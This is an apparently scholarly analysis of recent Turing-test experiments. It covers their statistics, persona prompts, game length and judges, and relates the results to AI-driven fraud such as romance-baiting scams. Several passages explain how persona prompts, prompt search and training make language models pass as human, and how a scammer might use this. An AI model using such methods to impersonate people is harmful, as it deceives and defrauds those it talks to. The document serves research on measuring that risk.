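Shah and Warwick's *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue* gives some support for this. It describes an experiment that mixed 24 pairs of human contestants with pairs of a machine and a person. Judges who recognised a contestant as human got that contestant's sex wrong half the time. The comparison is loose, since those judges were also looking for machines. The controls run by Adam and colleagues and at Granada also show that the benchmark can fall well below 50%.

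The statistical argument for skipping the control is also weak. With 37 games, the men's rate would have differed significantly from chance only if they had deceived at least 25 judges or at most 12. If their true rate had been 40%, an experiment of this size would have shown no significant difference more than three times out of four.

### Why a draw is hard to prove

The same difficulty affects any claim that a machine has matched people. If an experimenter turns Turing's rule into a significance test, and passes the machine unless judges do significantly better against it than against the men, the machine can pass just because there are few data. The test only measures whether the data would be surprising if the two rates were equal, and hardly any result is surprising in a small sample.

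Suppose GPT-4-Turbo had deceived 13 of the 37 judges (35%), compared with 57% for the men. A standard two-sided test at the 5% level would find no significant difference, so the machine would pass despite the 22-point gap. Passing is even easier in smaller experiments. If men deceived three out of five judges and the machine deceived none out of five, the difference would still not be significant, and the machine would pass. A developer who wanted a pass would therefore do best to run as few games as possible.

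Giunti separates the criterion for passing, which concerns a probability, from the data, which only estimate it. In his example, nine out of ten judges are right. The Wilson interval for the deception rate runs from 2% to 40%, so this apparent failure is compatible both with a hopeless impostor and with one nearly as good as the men in the experiment by Adam and colleagues. In the Finnish game with ChatGPT 5.2, the judges gave 17 right and 16 wrong verdicts, which is close to chance. But the interval runs from about 33% to 65%, so the judges may have had a real ability to spot the model that 33 verdicts were too few to reveal.

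Jones and Bergen say the problem is that researchers have to confirm there is no difference, while a critic can always reply that the researchers did not look hard enough. One of the two remedies they offer is a manipulation check, an easy comparison that judges ought to get right. In their own experiment, judges accepted the 1960s chatbot ELIZA as a person in only 22% of games. This shows that many judges were paying attention and that the experiment could detect a large difference, but not that it could detect a small one.

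The Canterbury team included no separate check of this kind, but the machine game served much the same purpose by showing that judges following this procedure could catch a weak impostor. However, those judges were looking for a machine, and different people judged the men. The control games lasted 24 minutes on average and the machine games 14, so it seems unlikely that the men succeeded because their judges were careless.

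The other remedy is to require the machine to do significantly better than the benchmark. This removes the reward for small experiments, but it is too strict for Turing's question, because a machine exactly as good as the men ought to pass but would nearly always fail, however many games it played.

Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one. The same test can score the imitation game. Before the experiment, the researchers choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would still accept as a match. With a margin of ten points, the test starts by assuming that the machine's deception rate is at least ten points below the men's. The researchers then calculate the difference *m* − *h* and a lower limit for it that allows for a 5% risk of error. If the lower limit is above −10 points, they reject the assumption and the machine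 passes.

This shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims that a machine matches people, because they have to collect enough data to show it. With too few games, the interval is wide, its lower limit falls below the margin, and the machine fails to pass.

The number of games needed depends on the margin, the expected deception rates and the power, which is the chance that a machine as good as the men will pass. For a 5% one-sided error and 80% power, the formula for each kind of game is:

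*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*h*(1 − *h*) + *m*(1 − *m*)] / margin²

The number 1.645 comes from the 5% error and 0.842 from the 80% power. If both true rates are about 50%, the expression in square brackets is 0.5. A ten-point margin, written as 0.10, then requires about 310 games of each kind. With three people in every control game and two in every machine game, and nobody playing twice, that is 1,550 people. Other margins give very different totals:

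| Margin | Games of each kind | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 78 | 390 |
| 15 points | 138 | 690 |
| 10 points | 310 | 1,550 |
| 5 points | 1,237 | 6,185 |

With the Canterbury experiment's 37 games of each kind, the smallest margin that gives 80% power is about 29 points. With that margin, a machine that deceived 28% of judges would count as a match for men who deceived 57%, which few people would accept. The experiment was large enough to detect a terrible impostor, which GPT-4-Turbo was. If GPT-4-Turbo had done about as well as the men, 37 games of each kind would have been too few to show it with useful precision.

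The figures in the table are also optimistic, because they are calculated for a machine exactly as good as the men. If the machine is five points worse and the margin is ten, only five points of the margin remain, and the experiment needs about four times as many games.

If the researchers used 50% as the benchmark, they would have to estimate only one rate. A ten-point margin would then need about 155 machine games and 310 people, a fifth as many people as with the control. This makes the Canterbury suggestion to skip the control understandable, but the reduction comes from treating the men's success rate as known when it isn't.

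Letting people play more than once would also reduce the number of people to recruit. However, Jones and Bergen found that judges became more accurate as they played more games. Verdicts from the same judge also tend to be similar, so ten games with one judge provide less information than ten games with ten judges. The calculation would have to allow for both effects. A fair design might let each judge play one game of each kind, with half starting with the man and half with the machine.

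The margin depends on what the result is for, so no formula can supply it. A ten-point shortfall might seem large in a test of thinking but trivial in fraud, because a program can hold many conversations at once. The Canterbury men deceived 21 times as many judges as GPT-4-Turbo did. If success in the game carried over directly to scams, a program with GPT-4-Turbo's deception rate would fool as many people as one of these men by talking to 21 times as many. If the men's rate were 50% and the program's 40%, the program would need only a quarter more conversations. A margin of 20 points or more could therefore be reasonable for a warning about fraud, and it would reduce the experiment to a few hundred people.

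The burden of proof may also belong on those who claim that the machine does worse than people. A non-inferiority test protects against announcing too early that a machine matches people, which is the right concern for someone who doubts that machines can think. Someone responsible for preventing fraud has more to fear from false reassurance, and could assume that the machine is within ten points of the men until there is evidence that it does worse than that. A small experiment would not provide enough evidence to reject this assumption. The Canterbury data would be enough to reject it for GPT-4-Turbo with that particular prompt, since the machine trailed the men by at least 35 points. The Finnish data would not be enough to reject it for ChatGPT 5.2, even if the judges had a real ability to spot the model.

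## The machine player and its instructions

In a Turing test, the judge talks to a system made up of a model, a prompt, software that times the replies, and rules about message length. Changing the prompt, the timing or the length rules can change the deception rate even if the model stays the same, yet people usually say that a particular model passed or failed.

Timing is the simplest example. A language model can write a paragraph in a few seconds, far faster than anyone types, so an experimenter usually has to slow it down. Wellyanto and colleagues made their program wait at least ten seconds after each message and then displayed the reply at 40 words a minute. Rules about message length and turn-taking matter too. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) put people and language models together in four-way chats that lasted three minutes. The people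 averaged 5.3 words per message. The machines wrote messages more than three times as long and sent about 3.5 times as many. A length limit and a turn-taking rule would have hidden much of this difference without making the models any better at conversation.

### The five-minute games in San Diego

Jones and Bergen ran two experiments at the University of California San Diego to measure how much the instructions matter. They released the results as a preprint in 2025 and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. The first experiment used 126 students, and the second used 158 people paid through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the honest player, and nobody learned after a round whether the verdict was right.

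The judge had a split screen with one conversation on each side and wrote first in both. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and conversations lasted at most five minutes before the judge had to say which contestant was human. The two experiments produced 1,023 games. The median conversation had eight messages, so the judge typically decided after about four replies from each contestant.

The four machine players were three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B) and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. A minimal prompt told the language models that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human. It also supplied things the human players would know, such as the rules, recent news and, in the student games, the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added instructions to play a rather introverted young person who knows internet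 culture and uses slang. GPT-4.5 and LLaMA played with each prompt, and GPT-4o played only with the minimal one. The software delayed each reply in proportion to its length and the length of the message before it.

The deception rates were as follows:

| Machine player | Students | Paid online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
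| LLaMA, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's deception rate and raised LLaMA's by 18 points. The same pool of judges talked to machines with and without the persona, in the same software, so the prompt almost certainly caused the difference. The choice of model mattered only when the prompt included the persona. In that case, GPT-4.5 beat LLaMA by 17 points, but with the minimal prompt GPT-4.5 did slightly worse than LLaMA, and neither group of judges found it significantly more convincing than ELIZA.

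In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a press release about the study, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do it. That limitation may already be disappearing. Segersven and Henttonen had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona prompt from a short description of their Finnish experiment, and judges did no better than chance at identifying it.

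A persona probably helps because developers train chatbots to be thorough and polite, and people have learned to recognise that style. The San Diego judges cited linguistic style more often than any other reason for their verdicts.

Temtsin and colleagues object to this kind of prompt. They compare the persona in an earlier two-player experiment, a cheeky young person who doesn't know much, to the boy that the chatbot Eugene Goostman pretended to be. A character like this gives the judge an excuse for the machine's mistakes. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style cannot fully explain the results of the three-player game, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person answering the same judge.

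Their reply is only partly convincing, since a real person may make a poor impression in four short messages. But who is right matters little in fraud, because a scammer can choose a character whose background explains odd answers, such as a foreigner with limited English.

### What ELIZA can and cannot check

ELIZA works by matching words in a message to a script, often turning the other person's statement into a question as a psychotherapist might. Jones and Bergen included it as a manipulation check, and it scored significantly below 50% in both groups, so the judges were not all guessing.

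A score of 23% still seems high for a program as simple as ELIZA. Some judges may have been careless, but others said they judged it human because they found it sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI system.

Carelessness cannot explain why judges chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real person in 73% of games, because guessing pulls a machine's score towards 50% and cannot raise it above that. In the worst case, every wrong verdict about ELIZA came from a judge who was guessing. Since half of all guesses are right, about 47% of judges would then have been guessing. If the same share had guessed about GPT-4.5, the other judges must have chosen it in about 93% of games to produce the overall rate of 73%.

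The San Diego experiments had no human impostor, since the people in them only had to be themselves. ELIZA cannot replace the man in Turing's control game, because including it shows only that judges catch a bad impostor.

Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Testing this would make a good control. If judges also picked people in that role as the human over other people 73% of the time, the character would explain most of GPT-4.5's score. A much lower rate would mean that GPT-4.5 is better than people at passing as human in that role.

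### How a machine can beat real people

A machine can beat real people at seeming human because judges can only compare each contestant with what they expect of a person and of a machine. Jones and Bergen argue that GPT-4.5 won because it matched judges' expectations of a person better than many real people did, and did not behave as they expected a machine to. The paid online participants were 39 years old on average, so their judges were often comparing someone near middle age with GPT-4.5 playing a young person who used slang. These judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in three-quarters of games.

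People also differ in how human they seem by text. If two real people competed, judges might regularly prefer the livelier one. A machine can therefore win by being more convincing than most people, even if it is no more human in any deeper sense.

The judges were deceived in 73% of games, but they would have been wrong only half the time if they could not tell the contestants apart. The sensitivity measure d′ comes to about −0.9, as far from zero as it would be if they had been right in 73% of games. The judges noticed a real difference but misread it. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this could count as a failure of indistinguishability, but it is more useful to a scammer than a perfect imitation.

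The advantage may not last, since it depends on what people currently expect. Once slang and typing errors become familiar signs of a chatbot, judges could use them to identify one.

### Why Canterbury and San Diego disagree

GPT-4-Turbo deceived only one of 37 judges at Canterbury, although it belongs to the same family of models as GPT-4.5. The two teams' experiments differed in almost every respect:

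| | San Diego | Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Best machine player | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Style the prompt asked for | Casual, with slang | Formal, with frequent errors |
| Delay before replies | Added by the software | Requested in the prompt |
| Setting | Online | Two supervised rooms |
| Time limit | Five minutes | None |
| Judges | Psychology students and paid online participants | University members, excluding computer science and philosophy |
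| Games per judge | Four | One |

Temtsin and colleagues chose their model by asking several chatbots whether they were bots and whether they were men or women, then holding a conversation of ten questions and answers. The GPT-4 family did best, and the team chose GPT-4-Turbo because it cost less than GPT-4. They instructed the model, which posed as a student, to answer in no more than two sentences and to use formal language with frequent grammatical errors, a style few students use in chat.

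The prompt also told the model to pause before answering, as if thinking and typing. A language model can't do this by itself, because the surrounding software controls when the text appears. The Canterbury paper doesn't describe any delay in the software, so the replies may have arrived suspiciously fast.

Comparing 3% with 73% exaggerates the disagreement, because it compares Canterbury's GPT-4-Turbo with San Diego's most successful machine. A fairer comparison is GPT-4o, also from the GPT-4 family, which had no persona and deceived 17% of the San Diego students. Among those students, changing only the model and the prompt lowered the deception rate from 69% to 17%, most of the way to Canterbury's 3%. Chance could account for part of the remaining 14 points, since the 95% intervals overlap (9% to 29% for GPT-4o and 0.5% to 14% for GPT-4-Turbo).

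This makes the model and the prompt the most likely explanation for the disagreement, but it doesn't prove that they caused it or show how much each contributed at Canterbury. The model's age probably doesn't explain the disagreement by itself, because GPT-4 with a persona did much better in the two-player game that Jones and colleagues ran, where its score was equivalent to about 41% in the three-player game.

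The lack of a time limit may have helped the Canterbury judges. But in Jones and Bergen's longer, 15-minute games, GPT-5 instructed to use the same persona still deceived 59% of judges.

The setting could also have mattered. Temtsin and colleagues point out that an online experimenter cannot control what happens around the players, such as a phone call in the middle of a game. A distracted honest player would make any machine look better. But distractions would also have helped ELIZA and GPT-4o, and the San Diego judges still caught each of them in more than three-quarters of games. The judges' experience is an unlikely explanation, because any benefit from practice would have gone to the San Diego judges, who played four times.

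To separate these causes, someone would have to run both prompts with both models under both procedures, using judges from one pool. Repeating the San Diego half exactly may no longer be possible, because OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result may hold for other language models because they think progress has become incremental. The San Diego results are a strong reason to doubt this. A different prompt changed GPT-4.5's score by 37 points, so a result from a single prompt is a poor guide even to how the same model would do with another prompt.

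The machine also did poorly in an older and much smaller experiment. Restrepo Echavarría ran ten seven-minute games with ChatGPT-4, and the judges identified it in nine. They said they could tell because its answers were more intelligent than the human's, which is the kind of mistake a persona prompt can prevent. With only ten games, the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

### What a failed game says about fraud

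A scammer needs only one prompt that works, so the figure that matters for fraud is the model's highest deception rate with any prompt the scammer can find. An experiment with a single prompt gives a minimum for this figure. If GPT-4.5 deceives 73% of judges with one persona, its best rate against similar judges is at least about that high. If it deceives 36% with a minimal prompt, its best rate could be anywhere above that, and in San Diego it was at least twice as high.

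Canterbury's upper limit of 14% applies only to the prompt that the team used. A model's failure to pass as a person is therefore poor evidence that it is safe, and running a thousand more games with the same prompt would hardly strengthen that evidence. Failure would be stronger evidence if skilled people had first spent weeks looking for a better prompt.

Jones and Bergen did a small search of this kind, trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and taking the best combinations into the main experiments. It was important to test those combinations again in new games, because the best score in a search is usually partly luck. Suppose ten prompts all had a true deception rate of 40%, and each was tested in 37 games. The best of them would score about 52% on average, by chance alone. A tester who reported that score would overstate the danger, but trying only one prompt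 could badly understate it.

A scammer can search for an effective persona more easily than a researcher can, because an operation that writes to thousands of strangers can give different groups different personas and keep the one that draws the most replies. In the UC San Diego press release, Jones says it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans.

Training can also make a model a better impostor. *HAL* (2026) had a language model read transcripts of the San Diego games, guess which contestant was human, and give its reasons. This produced 2,735 statements about what makes a conversation seem human, which the researchers condensed into traits for training other models. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewarded models during training when their replies passed for those of a real user. Another language model rated the results as more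 humanlike than those of other training methods, both in chats and on the discussion site Reddit. Such training could give a model a convincing manner without a persona prompt, so a test that varied only the prompt would miss this effect.

The San Diego persona may not work everywhere. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) used a trained classifier to tell social media posts by people from posts by language models. Adding a persona description made almost no difference for most models, and sometimes made their posts easier to detect. Examples of the writer's style and relevant context helped more. This doesn't contradict the San Diego result, because a classifier can pick up patterns that people miss, and the study tested posts rather than conversations. But a tester who tries only personas could miss instructions that work better.

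### Which models have played

No imitation game published by early December 2026 appears to have used a model released in 2026 as the machine player. The newest model used is ChatGPT 5.2, released in December 2025, which played in the Finnish experiment. The next newest is GPT-5, released in August 2025.

Several papers from 2026 used older models. Wellyanto and colleagues published in November 2026 but used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that is no longer available. Di Maio and colleagues used small, downloadable models, including one from OpenAI with about 20 billion adjustable numbers, compared with 405 billion in the LLaMA model that played in San Diego. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), 3,824 people each made one judgment about written answers by humans and by GPT-4 or GPT-5, with no live conversation. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tested language models as judges rather than players,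 using the San Diego transcripts.

The gap matters less for fraud because a scammer can use an old model. Anyone with enough computing power can run LLaMA-3.1-405B from a downloaded copy, and Meta cannot take those copies back.

Newer models also do not necessarily score higher. With the same persona prompt, GPT-5 deceived 59% of judges and GPT-4.5 deceived 73%, although the longer games may account for some of the difference. Jones and Bergen chose that prompt because it worked best in exploratory games they ran before GPT-5 existed. A prompt chosen for GPT-5 might have done better.

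## How long the questioning lasts

The longer games that GPT-5 played may have given the judges an advantage, but people who run the game disagree about how much time a judge should have. Turing left the length open, so treating an unlimited game as the proper version is an assumption.

### Turing's five minutes

Turing (1950) mentioned only one length, the "five minutes of questioning" in his fifty-year forecast. Jones and Bergen read this as a suggested length for the test and used it as the limit in their first two experiments. Warwick and Shah, in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, write as if Turing had fixed every conversation at five minutes.

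Temtsin and colleagues reply that Turing never specified a duration. Proudfoot, a member of the same team, adds in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* that Turing did not even require one, so judges might play until they are confident. In the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Oppy and Dowe treat the length of questioning as something experimenters can adjust. On their account, Turing fixed it for his forecast but not for the test.

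Turing's text supports the Canterbury team. He introduced the forecast as one of "my own beliefs", several pages after he had described the game. He also compared the game without the honest player to a viva voce, an oral exam that tests whether a student really understands something and usually lasts longer than five minutes. According to IEEE Spectrum, he said in 1952 that machines would need at least 100 years, twice as long as in the forecast. He may have become more cautious, but he may also have seen the forecast's threshold of five minutes and 70% as an early milestone. Still, five minutes is the right length for checking whether the forecast came true.

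In a test of fraud, the length of the game should depend on the scam. Five minutes is reasonable for imitating a scammer who poses as a bank employee, who may need only a few minutes of conversation, but too short for romance-baiting, which takes weeks.

### How long the Canterbury judges took

With no time limit, the Canterbury judges took much longer than five minutes. Their machine games averaged 14 minutes, with a median of 12, and their control games averaged 24. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes, and the judges were right in all four. Temtsin and colleagues timed each game up to the last message, so these figures leave out any time a judge spent thinking before placing the paper notes.

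The team suggests that the control games took longer because telling a man from a woman was harder, or because the judges became absorbed in the task. Waiting time may also explain the difference, since the judges had to wait for each reply before writing again. In the control game they waited for two people to type, but in the machine game one of the contestants was a program that may have answered almost at once. The control games would then have taken longer even if the judges had asked the same number of questions.

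Temtsin and colleagues advise researchers to plan at least 44 minutes for each game, which is the average length of a control game plus two standard deviations and would have covered 97% of their games. Researchers who run only machine games could plan about 23 minutes, which would have covered about 90% of the machine games at Canterbury. The team offers these figures for scheduling and objects to using them to cut a judge off.

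Minutes are also a poor measure of how much questioning takes place. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) used the same five-minute limit as the San Diego tests but reported 14 messages per conversation instead of eight.

### Whether short limits explain the earlier results

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that machines may have passed in other experiments because the games were too short. This is plausible, since a judge who has five minutes for two conversations sees only a few replies from each contestant, and people under time pressure may ask simpler questions. A machine can also use up a fixed period by writing long replies, although the limit of 300 characters per message in San Diego made this difficult.

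Rahimov and colleagues agree that the longer games explain Canterbury's result. They also tested a very small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. In a two-minute, two-player game, judges recognised the model 44% of the time when it had a humanlike persona and 68% of the time when it did not. In a five-minute, three-player game, those figures rose to 71% and 93%. But the longer game also added a second contestant, a quiz on the instructions and a 50-cent bonus for a right verdict. Any of these could have helped the judges, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the extra three minutes.

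The Canterbury team's own analysis gives its suggestion little support. The team used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a right verdict varied with the kind of game and its length. Length did not significantly predict whether the judge was right (p = 0.17).

This is not good evidence against the suggestion either. Taken at face value, the estimate means ten extra minutes would nearly double the odds of a right verdict, but the margin of error runs from a modest fall in the odds to roughly a fourfold rise. Only one judge was wrong in the machine games, so almost all the information about length came from the control games, in which nobody was looking for a machine.

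### Judges who stop when they are sure

When judges can end the game themselves, they tend to stop once they feel sure. They quickly identify a poor impostor correctly, but keep questioning a good one. The length of a game therefore depends partly on how hard the decision was, so comparing long games with short ones doesn't reveal how more time would have affected any particular judge's verdict.

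Suppose one question, put to both contestants, gives a judge enough evidence to be right 60% of the time. If each further question adds fresh evidence of the same quality, and the judge weighs all of it correctly, the judge would be right 69% of the time after four questions and 80% after eleven.

If the judge can instead continue until 90% sure, a game takes about 16 questions on average. Against a better machine, where a single question gives only 55% accuracy, it takes about 60. Either way, the judge is right in about nine games out of ten. The two machines would have almost the same deception rate, and only the length of their games would show that one was a much better impostor. A regression like Canterbury's would also find no link between length and accuracy, even though every question had helped the judge.

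Real judges are less patient than this and don't always weigh the evidence correctly. Volunteers who receive the same voucher whatever happens have little reason to ask 60 questions, and some will get bored and guess. Judges can also feel sure and still be wrong. In Canterbury's control games, the judges asked questions for 24 minutes on average, and 57% of them were wrong.

The five-minute games in the San Diego study may show this problem, because judges could give their verdict early. Judges were right more often in longer games against LLaMA, but less often in longer games against ELIZA. Judges who recognised ELIZA probably ended the game at once, so the longer games were mostly those in which it had confused the judge. This is more likely than a 1960s chatbot becoming more convincing with time. Across all the machines, the link between length and accuracy was positive but not statistically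 significant.

A later analysis of the San Diego transcripts, *Inverse Turing Bench*, also found no steady relationship between length and accuracy. The human judges had been close to chance at most lengths. Language models judging the finished transcripts had accuracy that rose and fell as the transcripts got longer, with Claude Opus 4.6 ranging from 59% to 86%. The models could not choose when to stop, but the same problem remains because the human judges had already set each transcript's length.

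An experimenter can avoid it by fixing the length in advance. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people pairs of equally long online discussions, one from Reddit and one that a language model had written on the same topic. People picked the real one 61% of the time, and length made no significant difference overall. Accuracy seemed to peak at eight comments and was close to chance at 16, perhaps because readers lost concentration. But these people could only read, and a judge who can ask questions may learn more from a longer conversation. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogues, found no significant effect of length either.

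### Fifteen minutes with no early exit

In a third experiment, Jones and Bergen no longer let judges stop early. They recruited 205 people through Prolific for 396 games of exactly 15 minutes each. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. LLaMA and GPT-5 played with the persona prompt, and ELIZA again served as the manipulation check.

The deception rates among paid online participants in the shorter and longer games were as follows:

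| Machine player | Up to 5 minutes | Exactly 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% (111 of 147) | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% (89 of 150) |
| LLaMA with persona | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% (84 of 151) |
| ELIZA | 27% (20 of 73) | 17% (16 of 95) |

The two experiments used different GPT models, so those scores can't isolate the effect of time. LLaMA and ELIZA were tested in both, and they did worse in the longer games, LLaMA by nine points and ELIZA by about eleven. Neither fall is statistically significant alone, but the combined fall is about ten points, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 18. Time may not be the only cause, because the experiments took place months apart and the judges in the longer one played fewer games. But the extra ten minutes probably helped the judges a little.

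The extra time did not help the judges enough to recognise LLaMA more often than chance. In the shorter games they had picked it as the human more often than the real person, and in the longer games they were close to guessing. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the machines passed by a narrower margin in the longer games and ask whether even more time would change the result. It might, but within the 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than those who exchanged fewer.

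A short time limit is unlikely to be the main reason the San Diego and Canterbury results differ. More than half of the Canterbury judges finished their machine games in less than 15 minutes, and all but one of the 37 were right. The San Diego judges had just as long with GPT-5 and LLaMA and did no better than chance.

### The unlimited games in Finland

The Finnish experiment by Segersven and Henttonen had no time limit, and ChatGPT 5.2 still passed. The games took place online over two weeks in May 2026. Of the 66 people who registered, 36 completed a game, each acting as the judge in one conversation and the honest player in another at the same time.

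The judge typed a question, which went to another participant and to ChatGPT. Both answers appeared at the same time, so the judge could not compare how fast the contestants replied. The software gave the model the length of the person's answer and instructed it to write about the same amount. After each pair of answers, the judge chose the contestant who seemed human, gave a reason and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Judges had to complete at least three rounds before giving a final verdict on the whole conversation.

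The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes but averaged only about five rounds, presumably because much of the time went on waiting, explaining verdicts and answering someone else's questions. The San Diego judges saw about eleven replies from each contestant in 15 minutes, so the Finnish games involved less questioning despite lasting longer. The Finnish games show that removing the time limit doesn't guarantee that judges will catch a machine, but they are weaker evidence about what a judge could achieve with an hour of continuous questions.

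Segersven and Henttonen scored the game with an identification ratio, which is the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones. This equals one minus the Cardiff pass rate. The ratio is 1 if every judge is right, 0 if right and wrong verdicts are equal in number, and −1 if every judge is wrong. The 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided verdicts gave a ratio of 1/36, or about 0.03.

A ratio near zero, like a deception rate of 50%, can mean either that the machine convinced half of the judges or that all of them were guessing. The Finnish result was closer to the first case, since only three judges gave their final verdict the lowest confidence rating.

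With only 36 games, the ratio is also imprecise (its 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36). The experiment had no weak chatbot, such as ELIZA, to check whether the judges could catch a poor imitation. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that the ratio alone can't distinguish a skilful machine from poor judging. Misleading cues probably contributed to the result, and the judges had to divide their attention between two roles.

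More questioning seems to have made the Finnish judges more confident without making them more accurate. They were undecided after 24% of individual rounds but in only 8% of final verdicts, while the ratio hardly changed from −0.02. Part of the rise in confidence may have come from knowing that the verdict was final. If the same thing happens in a scam, a long conversation could strengthen a target's trust in the machine.

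### Scams that run for weeks

Even the longest of these games is short compared with romance-baiting. If a scammer and a target exchanged 20 messages a day, they would exchange 560 in four weeks, about 25 times as many as in a typical 15-minute San Diego conversation. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests of an hour or several hours would give a better estimate of how well a model could sustain a long deception. Di Maio and colleagues built a platform that lets people keep taking part over time, although the chats in their experiment lasted three minutes. Another experiment simulated a scam for seven days, which is much closer to the length of romance-baiting.

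A short game can't measure a small risk of exposure that builds up over weeks. Suppose a machine has a 2% chance each day of making a mistake that exposes it. After four weeks, it would be undetected in 57% of conversations. With a 5% daily risk, it would be undetected in 24%. But in 100 one-day conversations, the two machines would be exposed about two and five times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The daily risk may also change. Targets who grow fond of the scammer may stop checking, while others may become suspicious when the conversation turns to money.

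Memory matters more over weeks than in a single game. A machine that mentions a sister on the first day must not claim to be an only child on the twentieth. A current language model can process a few hundred short messages at once, so an operator can usually supply the whole conversation each time the model replies. But the model can still contradict a detail in that conversation, and the target can scroll back to check.

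Judges in the Finnish games seldom looked for contradictions like this. They relied on consistency or other information from earlier in the conversation in 9 of 178 rounds, and doing so did not make them more accurate. A typical game had about five questions, so they had few earlier answers to compare. Weeks of messages would give a scammer's target far more answers to compare, but a target who trusts the scammer has little reason to check them.

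A scammer also needs initiative, which these games hardly test. In San Diego, Canterbury and Finland, the judge always began, and the machine mostly responded. The Canterbury prompt even told GPT-4-Turbo to seldom end a reply with a question. In a scam, the machine has to start a conversation with a stranger, revive it after a silence and choose the right moment to mention an investment. A longer version of the same game would require more answers but still wouldn't test these abilities.

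The scammer also has some control over when the conversation stops. A machine in Turing's game has to keep answering until the judge decides or time runs out. A scammer can claim to be at work when a question is difficult and reply hours later, ask for money early if the target seems ready, or drop anyone who becomes suspicious. The people still talking to the scammer after a month are therefore mostly those who never had serious doubts. Measuring the deception rate only among them would overstate how convincing the machine was, so a fair test would count everyone the scammer contacted, including those who stopped replying on the first day.

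## Who the judges are

A deception rate depends on the judges as well as the machine, because the same chatbot can pass with one group of people and fail with another. In the 1952 broadcast, Turing said that the jury "should not be expert about machines", but he was describing the jury version of the test. The 1950 paper refers only to an "average" judge, in its forecast. Requiring lay judges in the three-player game is therefore an assumption, like unlimited questioning.

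The assumption suits a test of fraud, since most people who receive a scammer's messages are not experts on chatbots. Jones and Bergen note that the Loebner Prize instead used a panel of expert judges, and that no program ever won its grand prize. The competition ended in 2020, before the current generation of chatbots, so its results are weak evidence of how experts would do against them.

The Canterbury team kept people from computer science and philosophy out of the machine game and people from psychology out of the control game. Each exclusion is reasonable, since computer scientists may know where language models go wrong, philosophers may have studied the Turing test, and psychologists may know about differences between men and women. But together the exclusions created the mismatch between the two games' players. Keeping all three groups out of both games would have avoided this but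 left fewer volunteers.

The exclusions can't explain why GPT-4-Turbo did so badly. Removing experts should have made it easier for the model to pass as human, yet the remaining judges almost always identified it as a machine.

It is also harder to say who counts as an expert now than in 1952, when hardly anyone had used a computer. Of the 66 people who registered for the Finnish game run by Segersven and Henttonen, 83% used language models and 18% used them daily. A psychology student who talks to a chatbot every day may know more about how it typically responds than a computer scientist who works on databases.

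### Knowledge and practice

The first evidence that skill matters came from the two-player experiment that Jones and Bergen released in 2023, which drew 1,979 people through social media. Judges who said they knew more about language models were more accurate (p = 0.012). However, the researchers tested at least five personal attributes, and after a standard correction for five tests, this result would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance.

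The link with practice was much stronger. Judges who had played more games were better at recognising both machines and people. Growing suspicion can't explain this, because more suspicious judges would have caught more machines but mistaken more people for machines. One version of GPT-4 deceived 43% of judges playing their first game, and its overall results imply a rate of about 28% in later games. But 88% of participants played fewer than four games, so the estimate relies heavily on a few enthusiasts, who may have been unusual from the start.

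In their 2026 paper, Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of age, knowledge of language models or frequency of chatbot use on judges' accuracy. Some attributes predicted accuracy in one group of judges. The number of games played, for example, had a significant effect among the paid online participants but not among students. In the 15-minute games, no personal attribute predicted accuracy.

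These experiments rule out a very large advantage for knowledgeable judges, but they could easily have missed a moderate one that would still be useful, because each judge in the five-minute games gave only four verdicts. Suppose judges' true accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points and correlated at 0.4 with their knowledge. Four verdicts measure a person's accuracy so crudely that the observed correlation would be only about 0.16. A correlation of that size would be statistically significant about half the time among the 158 online participants, and less than a quarter of the time in both that group and the smaller student group.

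Across all the five-minute games, students were right 61% of the time and paid online participants 47%. Jones and Bergen suggest that students did better because they could draw on what they shared with the honest player, such as current slang or places to eat on campus. Students also asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they did better with almost every kind of question, so their choice of questions is unlikely to be the main reason. Age does not obviously explain the gap either, because it did not predict accuracy among the online participants, whose ages varied widely.

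The students may have seemed to be better judges only because the honest player in their games was also a student, and students may be easier to recognise as human. To test this, an experimenter would need to have each group judge the other's conversations.

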